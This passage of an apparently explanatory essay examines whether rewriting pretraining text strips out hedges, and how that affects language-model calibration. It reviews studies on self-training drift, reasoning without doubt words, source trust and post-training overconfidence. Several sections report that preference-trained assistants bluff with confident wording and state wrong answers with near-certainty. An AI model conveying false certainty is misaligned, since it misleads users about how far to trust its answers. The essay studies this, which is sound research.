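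Auditing a corpus by counting hedges can miss a loss of information about uncertainty. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 claims start out hedged, and each pass removes 40 hedges and adds 40 to other claims. The count stays at 200, but the hedges eventually stop indicating which claims are doubtful. To detect this, an auditor would have to compare each claim with its source.

The formula assumes that $u$ and $d$ are the same for every claim and every pass. In Belem and colleagues' repeated paraphrases, the first pass caused the largest loss, so a constant $u$ estimated from that pass would overestimate the later losses.

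### What next-word training does with the result

A model trained on text with fewer hedges should write fewer hedges itself. Suppose a model trains on the 1,000 claims after a rewriter has removed 200 hedges, and learns to state 70% of the claims plainly. That matches its training text perfectly. But the model will sound too sure to users who assume that a plain statement is 95% likely to be true, because its plain statements are right only 85% of the time.

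The model's confidence in whole answers may be unaffected. Nakkiran and colleagues, who measure this confidence by grouping sampled replies by meaning, offer a theory of why pretraining should make it well calibrated:

1. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions and gets only 60% of them right.
2. It could then lower its training loss by shifting some probability away from its favourite answer whenever it is 70% confident.
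3. Training should already have found any improvement that is this easy to learn, so a fully pretrained model shouldn't have the problem.

The improvement is easy to learn only if the model can tell, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up at each answer. A model can plausibly do this for "What is the capital of France?" but not for a long calculation. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. They have only partly proved that training finds such improvements, so they tested the theory in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the pretrained models, regardless of size, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. When the same models reasoned step by step about maths problems, they were underconfident.

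When replies are grouped by meaning, "It was probably the heat" and "It was the heat" fall into the same group. Both sentences teach the model to answer "heat", so the theory gives no reason to expect that deleting "probably" will change the model's confidence in that answer. But if an editor deletes an alternative, such as "or maybe a spill" from "It was the heat, or maybe a spill", the training text loses some of its support for the answer "a spill".

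The theorem also covers other ways of grouping replies. If replies are sorted into hedged and plain, a model is calibrated when the probability it assigns to a plain reply matches how often the text is plain. On this account, polishing the corpus should change how the model phrases its answers but leave its ranking of them mostly alone. Removing the hedges would also affect the ranking if models learn to give hedged claims less weight, but the theory doesn't establish whether they do.

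The theory guarantees calibration only on the distribution of text the model trained on. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that modern corpora are varied enough for models to behave as if they had trained on ordinary trivia and maths questions. They expect exceptions, such as the myths in TruthfulQA. If most pages repeat the same mistake, a model can fit its training text well and still give the wrong answer with high confidence.

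Good calibration doesn't prevent errors either. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses a similar argument about training loss to show that pretraining naturally leads to calibration, and that a calibrated pretrained model must sometimes produce false statements. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would avoid false statements, but it would be bad at predicting text in which people mostly give answers.

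### Disagreement between documents

A model can learn uncertainty from a corpus without hedges if the documents disagree. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, tested this with short biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half had a second biography that gave a different university or employer. The researchers continued pretraining four models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on these texts and then had the models complete sentences about each person.

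The models split their probability almost evenly between the conflicting answers. GPT-2 XL gave 0.43 to one and 0.41 to the other, and the other three models gave each answer between 0.34 and 0.40. When the researchers left out the contradictory biographies, the models gave the remaining answer a probability of 0.60 to 0.66.

The doubt appeared in the models' probabilities but not in their wording. A user who asked once would probably get one university, stated as fact. When Pham and colleagues phrased the prompt in five ways, three of the models changed which of the two answers they favoured for about two thirds of the people. Asking repeatedly would therefore reveal the doubt.

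Models could in principle learn to favour the correct side instead of copying the split. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, gave models maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the correct solution's share of the probability that the models assigned to all the solutions his error generator could produce. A model that copied the corpus would score 50%.

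When the errors were random, the correct solution got 59% in a model with 86 million parameters and less than 50% in smaller ones. When one false rule produced all the errors of a given type, the correct solution's share stayed between 43% and 49% at every size, and most of the shortfall came from the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. In a separate experiment, the correct solution did beat one false rule, for reasons Krestnikov couldn't explain. These models are tiny and the task is artificial, but the results suggest that a model's confidence mostly follows how often the corpus gives each answer, and that a consistent mistake is harder to reject than scattered ones.

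Polishing each document separately preserves disagreement between documents. If 70 pages attribute the dead fish to heat and 30 attribute them to a spill, removing every "probably" doesn't change that split. But when a claim appears on only one page, a hedge could be the only sign of doubt about it in the whole corpus, so polishing may do the most damage to obscure claims.

Rewriting can also change the balance between the two sides. Nemotron-CC, for example, can contain six versions of a top-quality document but only one of a document from the middle levels. If two such documents disagreed about the fish, the top-quality document's answer would appear in six of the seven texts, or 86%. The model would give that answer a higher probability without any new evidence for it.

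### When cleaning removes the disagreement

A filter that keeps only the most common answer would do more damage. In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) analyse a close parallel in datasets for training classifiers. Several people label each example, but the developers often publish only the majority's choice. Cheng and colleagues mention a collection of skin lesion images in which harmless lesions are identified by doctors' consensus, with no record of how many doctors disagreed.

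Suppose each of nine doctors independently has a 70% chance of labelling a lesion harmless. A model that trains on all their labels for many such lesions should learn to predict "harmless" with 70% confidence. A model that trains only on the majority label for each lesion should learn to predict it with about 90% confidence, because that is how often at least five of the nine doctors will choose "harmless".

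Cheng and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple statistical model with two possible labels. Training on all the labels recovers the right probabilities. Training on only the majority label for each example finds roughly the right dividing line but exaggerates confidence, by an amount that grows with the square root of the number of labellers. In their experiments on real and partly synthetic data, models trained on all the labels were also better calibrated.

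Majority labels are more robust, though, if the statistical model is wrong about how people label, for example because some labellers are much less reliable than others. A corpus developer might make the same argument for discarding unreliable pages. Removing a page because its author invents things is reasonable, but removing it because it disagrees with the others makes the corpus look more certain than the evidence justifies.

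None of the rewriting projects described above takes a majority vote across documents. But a rewriting model could have a similar effect if it changed each page to match its own answer, and the Nemotron-CC prompt that calls for "the correct answers" allows that. If the model changed the 30 pages about a spill to say that heat killed the fish, every page in the corpus would give the same cause. That would improve the corpus if the model was right, but if it was wrong, the corpus would lose both the correct answer and the disagreement that signaled doubt.

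### The feedback loop

When models train on one another's text, a small loss could build up over generations. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, treat this as a calibration problem. They use "miscalibration" broadly, to include models whose outputs cover too narrow a range of the valid responses. If such a model writes training data, the next model learns from the narrower range and may narrow it further. They propose ensuring that models are calibrated in this sense before they generate data. Until then, they propose adding variety with methods such as prompting a model to write as different personas.

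Their passage on the loop is short, offers no experiment and doesn't discuss hedges. Applied to hedges, the proposal would help only partly, because a rewriter has to keep each hedge on the right claim as well as preserve the overall range of certainty. A rewriter that strips the hedge from 20% of hedged claims ($u = 0.2$) and adds one to 5% of unhedged claims ($d = 0.05$) keeps the hedged share of a corpus at 20% if it starts there, so its output has the right range. But it still moves hedges from doubtful claims to sure ones.

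*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) extends the information argument to models trained only on their own output. Without an independent signal, such a model can't systematically gain information about the world. In the paper's example, a model that judged whether replies met a user's requirements was trained repeatedly on its own verdicts. It became stricter each time until it rejected nearly everything, although the replies never changed. Training on its own output therefore doesn't necessarily make a model more accepting of what it reads.

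There is also a reason to expect no drift at all. If a model answers "heat" 70% of the time, a large sample of its answers will be about 70% "heat", and training on them will pull it towards the 70% it already has. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, express this as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\bigr] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = 0.$$

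Here $p_\theta(y)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to output $y$. The left side is the average push that the model's own outputs exert on its parameters. It is zero because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are.

Sumit and colleagues then ran five rounds in which a model with 1.7 billion parameters answered 3,000 trivia questions and trained on its answers. Its accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test barely changed, falling from 57.3% to 56.7%. The researchers had adjusted its confidence to match its accuracy at the start, but by the end its confidence was 4.9 percentage points too high. On the 20% of questions it was most confident about, its accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

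They traced the drift to two common shortcuts. The model trained on each answer twice, which pulled it towards whichever answer it had happened to give. It also generated text with a setting that ignores the least likely words, so any word with a probability of 95% or more became certain. When they removed both shortcuts, the variety of the model's answers stayed flat, though they ran that version only once. In another single run, training only on the model's more confident answers left it 4.6 points overconfident, while training on a random half caused almost no drift.

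The experiment measured confidence in multiple-choice options, not hedging, and the model wrote answers instead of rewriting documents. Synthetic rewriting is further from the case in which nothing should drift, because a developer who asks for text in the style of Wikipedia doesn't want a faithful sample of the web. The zero-average argument therefore doesn't rule out a change in tone.

Original text can limit the change. Suppose each new corpus consists of a share $o$ of fresh pages, in which a share $h_0$ of the claims are hedged, and the rest is a rewrite of the previous corpus. The hedged share then settles at

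$$h^* = \frac{o\,h_0 + (1-o)\,d}{1-(1-o)(1-u-d)}.$$

If 70% of pages are fresh and half the claims on them are hedged, the share of hedged claims in the corpus settles at 47% instead of 20%, with $u$ and $d$ unchanged. The hedges in fresh text are also still attached to the claims their writers doubted. But if people polish their pages with chatbots before posting them, so that only 30% of the claims on fresh pages are hedged, the share settles at 29%.

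## Training experiments with confident text

Training on text without hedges should change a model's wording, but theory doesn't settle whether it also changes the model's confidence in its answers. The closest experiments so far are in mathematics, where models' written reasoning often includes interruptions such as "wait" or "maybe". Researchers have trained models on solutions without these interruptions and measured the effect on the models' scores.

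### Correct solutions without doubt

In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) told five models to solve maths problems "without expressing uncertainty or doubt". They then trained each model further on its own correct solutions to 800 problems. They tested the models on AIME 2024, an American school contest with 30 hard problems.

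| Model | Solved before training, best setting | Solved before training, temperature 0 | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 15 | not reported | 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 24 | 15 | 13 |

The most striking drop, from 80.0% to 43.3% for the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, may be exaggerated because the 80.0% is the best of three results at different settings. At temperature 0, the same model scored only 50.0% before this training. Kim and colleagues don't state which setting they used afterward. If they used temperature 0, as they did for other retrained models, the fair comparison is 15 problems solved before training and 13 after, a difference that could easily be luck. The Qwen models lost only two to four problems each. Still, all five models got worse, which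 would be a surprising coincidence if the training had no effect.

The experiment also lacks a control. Further training on 800 solutions might hurt a model whether or not the solutions express doubt. A second paper by the same team, *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), makes that comparison.

### Doubtful and confident solutions compared

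In the second paper, researchers got confident solutions by showing the model the answer. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B 100 problems it usually failed, with different amounts of help, and counted how often it used ten words that tend to signal doubt, including "wait", "maybe", "perhaps" and "check". The last column is calculated from the previous two.

| What the model saw besides the problem | Average length in tokens | Doubt words per solution | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
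|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A correct solution without its reasoning | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A solution it had written with full help | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| A correct solution with all its reasoning | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

They then trained one copy of the model on 800 correct solutions it had written without help, and another on 800 correct solutions it had written with full help.

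| Test | Before training | After doubtful solutions | After confident solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8% | 51.0% | 20.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 40.0% | 12.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 89.1% | 87.7% | 57.0% |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 90.9% | 65.5% |

This is much stronger evidence than the first experiment provided. The doubtful solutions did little harm, so extra training alone can't explain the fall. The effect is also large and appears on all four tests.

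It is less clear that the missing doubt caused the lower scores. The doubtful solutions averaged about 12,000 tokens and the confident ones about 2,000. Had the model used doubt words at its usual rate, the shorter solutions would have averaged about 26 each, down from 182.5. About 90% of the fall in doubt words therefore comes from the solutions being shorter, and only about 10% from doubt words appearing less often per line. A model trained on short solutions may learn to stop too early, which would lower its scores even if every remaining sentence were suitably cautious.

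The confident solutions also differ in content. A model that has seen the answer doesn't need to try approaches that fail, so its solution doesn't show how to recover from one. Kim and colleagues similarly say that these solutions rely on information the model won't have in a test. Deleting only "maybe" from a solution would change it much less. To separate these explanations, someone could train a third copy on the long solutions with only the doubt words removed, and a fourth on short solutions that express plenty of doubt.

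### Penalising and inserting doubt

Kim and colleagues came closer to isolating doubt by penalising the ten words directly. They used reinforcement learning, which normally rewards whatever leads to a correct answer, but trained the model to use the words less even when its answer was right. Scores fell, though by less than when the model learned from confident solutions. The researchers call this causal evidence, and it probably is. But the answers also became shorter, so length remains a confound. Penalising "wait" and "check" may also discourage the model from going back over its work, which matters more than the words.

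An experiment in the first paper mostly avoids that problem, because it involves no training and adds only a few words. The researchers took solutions that had ended in a wrong answer, cut them off partway, inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. About 15% then reached the right answer. Fewer did without the phrase, and almost none did when the researchers had kept the first 90% of the solution. "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right" also helped, although it contains no instruction to check anything.

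The experiments did not include a neutral phrase such as "Let me continue", so some of the benefit could come from any interruption. The phrases were also tested only on failed solutions, and doubt might spoil some correct ones. In a sample from four reasoning models, when doubt arose without an obvious error, the solution had actually gone wrong only 24% of the time on average. Such doubts may still be useful in a long proof, where an unnecessary check takes a few seconds but a missed error can make the answer wrong. They would be much less useful to a reader deciding which sentences to trust.

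When a model writes "wait" while reasoning, it can go back and fix a mistake, whereas a hedge in an article, such as "the heat probably killed the fish", usually just describes how sure the writer was. The results therefore apply more directly to text in which somebody works through a problem, such as a forum thread or a recorded maths lecture. An editor who turns a lecture into a tutorial may remove the mistake as well as the "hang on", and a model trained on the tutorial would see only the steps that worked.

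### How easily the habit returns

A small dataset might also restore a model's tendency to express doubt, if a few hundred examples are enough to remove it. Kim and colleagues tested this with LIMO, a set of 800 solutions that use the word "wait" an average of 77 times each. Three Qwen models improved on AIME 2024 after training on it, by as much as 2.6 times. If a polished corpus left a model too confident in its reasoning, a developer could perhaps repair it with a similarly small dataset.

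But the same 800 solutions made several other models much worse. The models that improved already gave a reasonable probability to words like "wait" at the points where the solutions used them, while the models that got worse gave those words a much lower probability. The researchers infer that a model needs some prior familiarity with this way of writing to learn it quickly. If so, pretraining text could matter even though later training changes the habit so easily, because a model that had rarely seen anyone hesitate might be hard to teach. The models also differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation.

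### Where suppressing doubt did no harm

Training a model to sound confident can also make it better at the task it is trained on. In self-distillation, one copy of a model is given the correct solution and acts as the teacher, and a second copy, without the solution, learns to match the teacher's word choices. Kim and colleagues re-examine earlier work by Hübotter and colleagues, which found that models trained this way were more concise and more accurate on science questions, programming and software tool use than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

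Kim and colleagues found the reverse in mathematics, where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B's score on AIME 2024 fell by about 40% when the teacher saw full solutions. They think the results differ because the maths tasks are more varied. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six main types, such as balancing a reaction or calculating a molecular weight, and the test questions are of the same types. The maths set has about 14,000 distinct problems, and the tests contain unfamiliar ones.

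To test this explanation, they trained Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 maths problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly raised scores on the training problems while making answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it began to fall behind ordinary reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024 and MATH-500, however, scores fell most for the models trained on the fewest problems.

Training a model to suppress doubt on a narrow task is harmless only if users stick to that task. A company that wants a model just to balance chemical equations may not need it to say "maybe", but a general assistant often gets unfamiliar questions, and developers rewrite pretraining corpora mainly to build general models.

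### Accuracy instead of calibration

None of these scores measures calibration. A model whose accuracy falls from 51% to 20% could remain calibrated if its confidence fell by the same amount. It could also become badly overconfident, which is the worry about polished text.

Kim and colleagues offer an indirect measurement using token entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it strongly favours one. After self-distillation, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B's average entropy fell from 0.378 to 0.248, which the researchers describe as a genuine reduction in internal uncertainty. Accuracy also fell, so the model appears to have become more overconfident.

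The missing doubt words can't explain much of such a drop in entropy. They tend to appear where entropy is high, but they make up only about 1.4% of the tokens in an unaided solution. Removing them all would lower that solution's average entropy from 0.385 to about 0.37, while solutions the model wrote with full help averaged 0.218, so the model was also more certain of its other words.

But confidence in the next word is different from confidence in the answer. In their first paper, the same researchers showed that entropy declines at similar rates in correct and incorrect solutions, and argued that it is a poor indicator of whether the model will reach the right answer. The result also didn't appear in one of the two models they tested. For Qwen3-8B without its reasoning mode, entropy was 0.100 before self-distillation and 0.099 after.

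A better way to measure confidence would be to have a model solve each problem many times and see how often its answers agree, as Nakkiran and colleagues did. Kim and colleagues have released trained models from the self-distillation experiments, so someone could check, without training new ones, whether confidence measured this way still matches accuracy.

### A study that did measure calibration

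Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* that calibration worsens before accuracy does when models train on synthetic text. If so, developers who watch only benchmark scores would miss the early decline in calibration.

They used Pythia, a family of public models, in sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They first trained each model on examples of a task, such as school maths problems with solutions. The model then wrote its own examples, and the researchers mixed these with the originals in shares from 0% to 50% and trained the model again. In some cases, they repeated the cycle three times. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model on maths, with 30% synthetic examples, they report:

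| Training cycle | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Before synthetic data | 24.1% | 0.08 |
| First | 23.8% | 0.14 |
| Second | 21.3% | 0.21 |
| Third | 18.9% | 0.28 |

The paper reports that calibration error rose by 75% in the first cycle while accuracy hardly changed. Elsewhere, it gives the accuracy for the same model, task, share and cycle as 19.3% and calls the drop statistically significant. These two accuracy results can't both be right. If 19.3% is correct, accuracy and calibration got worse together, so calibration gives no early warning.

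The lower figure would also change the explanation for the model's overconfidence. Du and colleagues report that the model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 5 percentage points before the synthetic data and by 11 after the first cycle. If accuracy fell from 24.1% to 19.3% and confidence stayed the same, the gap would grow from 5 points to 9.8. Most of the increase would then come from the model getting worse at maths, with little change in its confidence.

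The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how long before the drop in accuracy the warning appears: two to three generations in the introduction and one to two in the conclusion. No experiment ran for more than three cycles.

Even a sound version of this study would provide little evidence about polishing. The researchers deliberately left the synthetic examples unfiltered, and a model that solves 24% of maths problems will mostly write wrong solutions. Training on confident mistakes could easily harm calibration. By contrast, a rewriter that turns a web page into Wikipedia-style prose is supposed to preserve the page's content, so any damage would come mainly from the changed wording.

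### Whether models learn whom to trust

A hedge in the training data can improve a model's beliefs only if it affects how strongly the model learns the claim. If a model learns "the heat probably killed the fish" and "the heat killed the fish" equally strongly, deleting "probably" changes only how the model writes.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can learn to tell good sources from bad. They gave famous people meaningless aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra, and trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages:

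1. Some documents define an alias, and others ask and answer questions about it, such as what xyz did for a living. One random six-letter tag appears in front of definitions that fit the answers, and a different tag appears in front of definitions that don't.
2. The model trains on definitions of new aliases, with no questions or answers. All of these definitions are correct, but some carry the reliable tag and some the unreliable one.

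When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag. It had learned in the first stage which tag was reliable, and this affected how much it learned from new text. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs, and it became noticeable only in models with at least 1 billion parameters.

A hedge could work in the same way. If other documents often contradict claims that contain "may", a model could learn to give such claims less weight, and removing the word would remove a useful tag. But the tags in the main experiment were perfectly reliable, and the effect shrank when Krasheninnikov and colleagues made them less so. "May" is much less reliable than those tags because people hedge out of politeness as well as doubt.

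One result is also hard to explain. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a brand-new tag than on those with the reliable tag. If it had simply learned to trust the reliable source, it should have done better on those with the reliable tag. This pattern did not appear when the model trained on both stages at once.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found much less sensitivity to sources in more realistic text. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 machine-written documents that treated a false claim as true, for example that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. In three new versions of the documents, they attributed the claim to well-known people and institutions, attributed it to plausible invented ones, or removed every sign of who was speaking. The model came to believe the claim about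 equally in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the belief on some tests, but this changed much more of the text than changing the names did.

These results can both be right. In the cake experiment, thousands of documents made the same claims, and that repetition could overwhelm any effect of the source. Slocum and colleagues found that belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, so source names might matter more near that threshold. The training documents also never showed the invented institutions being wrong, so the model had no particular reason to treat those institutions as unreliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues included examples of sources being wrong in their first stage of training.

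In another test, more relevant to hedging, Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents, some of them vague about the false claim, and had Claude revise them in different ways. Asserting the claim more clearly and directly substantially strengthened the trained model's belief in it, as did removing contradictions. Making the documents look more realistic mattered much less. This hints that a model would believe "the heat killed the fish" more strongly than a cautious version. The evidence is only suggestive, because a vague document may barely mention the claim, and the researchers didn't add or remove hedges separately.

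Some evidence also suggests that models respond to hedges in their input. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) added words such as "possibly" to the factual statements used to test several models. In the Gemma 3 models, "possibly" brought confidence closer to accuracy, and across models such words helped more consistently than numerical phrases like "I'm 0% confident". The paper suggests that models may interpret numerical phrases less reliably because they are rarer in training text. If that is right, a model trained on a corpus without "possibly" might interpret the word less reliably too. These results don't show whether models retain the hedges attached to particular claims in their training data.

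On balance, models of moderate size can learn to discount an unreliable source, but none of these studies showed that they similarly discount claims with ordinary hedges. The effect of stripping hedges from a corpus could therefore range from a change of tone to a loss of information about which claims are doubtful.

### Models trained from scratch on marked doubt

*It's All Training* (2026), from the AI company PleIAs and several universities, comes closer to testing pretraining itself. The researchers used other models to write SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens based on about 58,000 Wikipedia articles, and trained several models on it from scratch. Many of the documents contain a question, some reasoning and an answer. Special symbols in the reasoning mark points as certain or uncertain, and about a fifth of the questions in the main set should be answered with a refusal, a correction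 or a hedge.

The researchers asked four of these models what they knew about 500 subjects and checked the answers against Wikipedia. They compared answers whose reasoning contained mostly "certain" symbols with answers whose reasoning contained mostly "uncertain" ones.

| Model size (parameters) | Factual score, mostly "certain" | Factual score, mostly "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|
| 56 million | 0.17 | 0.17 |
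| 350 million | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 600 million | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 13 billion, of which 1 billion are active at a time | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The three larger models learned to use the symbols in a way that partly reflected their own accuracy. They also made 15% to 20% fewer claims when unsure. This is encouraging evidence that a model can learn meaningful expressions of doubt from pretraining text. But the paper overstates the result by calling the symbols calibrated. They help to rank answers only roughly, since even the best model's "certain" answers scored only 0.50.

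The researchers also retrained the 600-million-parameter model on the same questions and answers without the reasoning. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular myths, fell by 9.1 points, while its recall of facts hardly changed. That fits the idea that marking doubt in training text makes models more truthful. However, this retraining removed all of the reasoning along with the symbols, and the paper doesn't compare the two versions' calibration.

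Training text can also teach a model to decline. When the researchers asked about 600 subjects outside the corpus, their largest SYNTH model declined to answer for 67%, compared with 20% for subjects in the corpus. OLMoE, a model of similar active size trained on web text, declined for only 7%. Its training data probably covered many of these subjects, so the lower rate doesn't show that it is less honest. When the models answered, 81% of OLMoE's checkable claims were right, compared with 62% of the SYNTH model's.

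### The missing experiment

What these studies leave out is a comparison between two models that differ only in whether their pretraining text kept its hedges. A good version would start with documents in which people express real doubt, such as health advice, scientific papers and interview transcripts. A model would rewrite them once, and software and human checkers would restore any hedge that the rewrite had lost. The researchers would then make further versions by editing only the hedges:

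| Version of the corpus | Hedges |
|---|---|
| Faithful | Each hedge stays on its original claim |
| Stripped | The editor removes every hedge |
| Shuffled | The number of hedges stays the same, but the editor moves them to random claims |

Removing the hedges from a single rewrite is better than asking a model for a cautious version and a confident one. The experiments on maths show that asking for confidence can also change the length and content of the text. Removing only the hedges would barely change the length, and the researchers could train each model on the same number of tokens.

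The shuffled version separates the effect of how often hedges appear from the effect of where they appear, which the stripped version combines. If a model trained on the shuffled version is as well calibrated as one trained on the faithful version, it learned how often to hedge but nothing from where the hedges were. If its confidence is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, the position of the hedges mattered.

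The corpus should also include claims whose truth the researchers control. They could write about several thousand invented people, as Pham and colleagues did, and make 60% of the hedged claims true and 95% of the plain ones. This would repeat the tag experiment with "probably" in place of six random letters. Other documents would confirm or contradict half of the claims, so the model could learn how often each kind is true. The test would use the other half. A model that had learned this perfectly would assign a probability of about 60% to a hedged claim and 95% to a plain one. A model trained on the stripped version could not tell the two apart.

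The researchers would need to measure computed probabilities, whole-answer confidence and wording separately. They should report both AUROC and calibration error, and compare accuracy so that they don't mistake a less capable model for an overconfident one. With 10,000 questions, chance would move each accuracy figure by about half a percentage point, so a 2-point difference would be detectable. But two training runs on identical text can differ, so each version of the text needs several runs.

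These experiments would need little compute by the standards of the field. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes very roughly 80 hours on one high-end chip, so five runs of each version would take about 1,200 chip-hours, less than a tenth of what Niklaus and colleagues used to generate FinePhrase. The main risk is that models this small would miss an effect that larger ones would show. The tag effect only began to appear at about this size, in models trained on far more text.

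Continuing to train an existing model on the three versions would take less compute. But its earlier training data would already include a lot of hedged text, so a null result would show only that hedging is hard to train away. In either case, the researchers should test the models before turning them into assistants, and again after giving them all the same post-training. A difference that disappears after post-training would matter little to users, even if it was clear in the pretrained models.

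## Post-training as a rival explanation for overconfident wording

Post-training could make assistants sound too sure whatever their pretraining text was like. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people to choose between pairs of answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those choices, and train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that RLHF teaches models to bluff, because raters penalise admissions of uncertainty and the reward model learns to do the same.

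### Before and after preference training

For *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to nine assistants from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families in 2023. With a plain prompt, only 5% of replies contained any hedge or booster. When prompts asked the models to explain their reasoning, state their certainty or both, 20% of replies contained a booster and 14% a hedge.

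The researchers then looked at earlier versions of some of these models. The base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used more hedges than boosters, as did a GPT-3 model with only supervised fine-tuning. The versions with RLHF used more boosters than hedges. Polished pretraining text can't explain this reversal in Llama 2, because the base model and the assistant learned from the same pretraining text, but it could still have lowered the rate of hedging that both started with.

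Zhou and colleagues also tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions about capital cities. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, replies with a booster 0.82 and replies with a hedge −1.86. A model trained on these scores would learn to drop boosters as well as hedges and say "It's Nouakchott", which would still sound confident. When 25 people had to decide whether to rely on an AI's answer or look it up, they relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers with a booster.

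The evidence about human raters is weaker. In the datasets used to train the reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose, while boosters appeared in 2.95% and 2.72%. Hedges were therefore 12% more common in rejected texts and boosters 8%, a small difference. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. But hedged answers may also be worse answers, and raters could have rejected them for that reason. A better test would show raters the same answer with and without "I think".

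### Confidence in the probabilities

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured models' computed probabilities rather than their wording. They asked five base models and their post-trained versions 22,267 trivia questions, then counted the wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. Post-training increased the number of these errors 10- to 35-fold.

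Those multiples exaggerate the problem, because the post-trained models also gave many more correct answers at that level of confidence. The first two columns of figures, calculated from the paper's counts, show how many of the near-certain answers were wrong.

| Model | Near-certain answers that were wrong: base | The same: post-trained | Calibration error (ECE): base | The same: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
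| Mistral-7B | 3.9% | 24.8% | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.6% | 25.6% | 0.042 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.6% | 10.7% | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 3.2% | 10.5% | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.7% | 23.5% | 0.066 | 0.371 |

A well-calibrated model should get at most 5% of these answers wrong. All five base models stay within that limit, but none of the post-trained models do.

Part of the change comes from the chat format. When Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models the same bare prompts as the base models, between 49% and 85% of the increase in near-certain errors disappeared. They conclude that changes to the models' weights explain most of the increase, but their counts support that for only one of the three models, and barely. The counts are also inconsistent between experiments, since Qwen3-8B's near-certain errors rise 35-fold in the main experiment and 10-fold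 in this one. Even with bare prompts, the post-trained models made 4 to 14 times as many near-certain errors as the base models, so training clearly has an effect.

Averaging over tokens may account for some of the chat format's influence. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 50% and each of 15 surrounding tokens 99.9%, the geometric mean is 96%. A full sentence can therefore count as near-certain even when the model gives the answer in it only a 50% probability.

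The most direct evidence that post-training matters comes from comparing post-training methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and keeps rewarding it for widening the gap between them. Huang and colleagues limited how wide the gap could grow when the model was unsure. In long training runs on Mistral-7B, this led to up to 35% fewer near-certain errors than standard DPO, with the same pretraining text in both cases.

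This kind of narrowing can happen without machine-polished pretraining text. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that the entropy of a Pythia model's output fell steadily during reinforcement learning, and Pythia was trained on the Pile, a dataset from 2020. Lower entropy is not in itself overconfidence, since a model should become more confident as it improves.

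The Qwen3 base models' probabilities are about as well calibrated as those of the other three. Qwen3 may have been trained on rephrased text, since the earlier Qwen-2.5 is on DatologyAI's list of models linked to such text. If so, the rephrasing doesn't seem to have harmed calibration much. This is weak evidence because we don't know how much rephrased text went into Qwen3, and it doesn't show how rephrasing affects a model's wording.

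### Uncertainty phrases in instruction data

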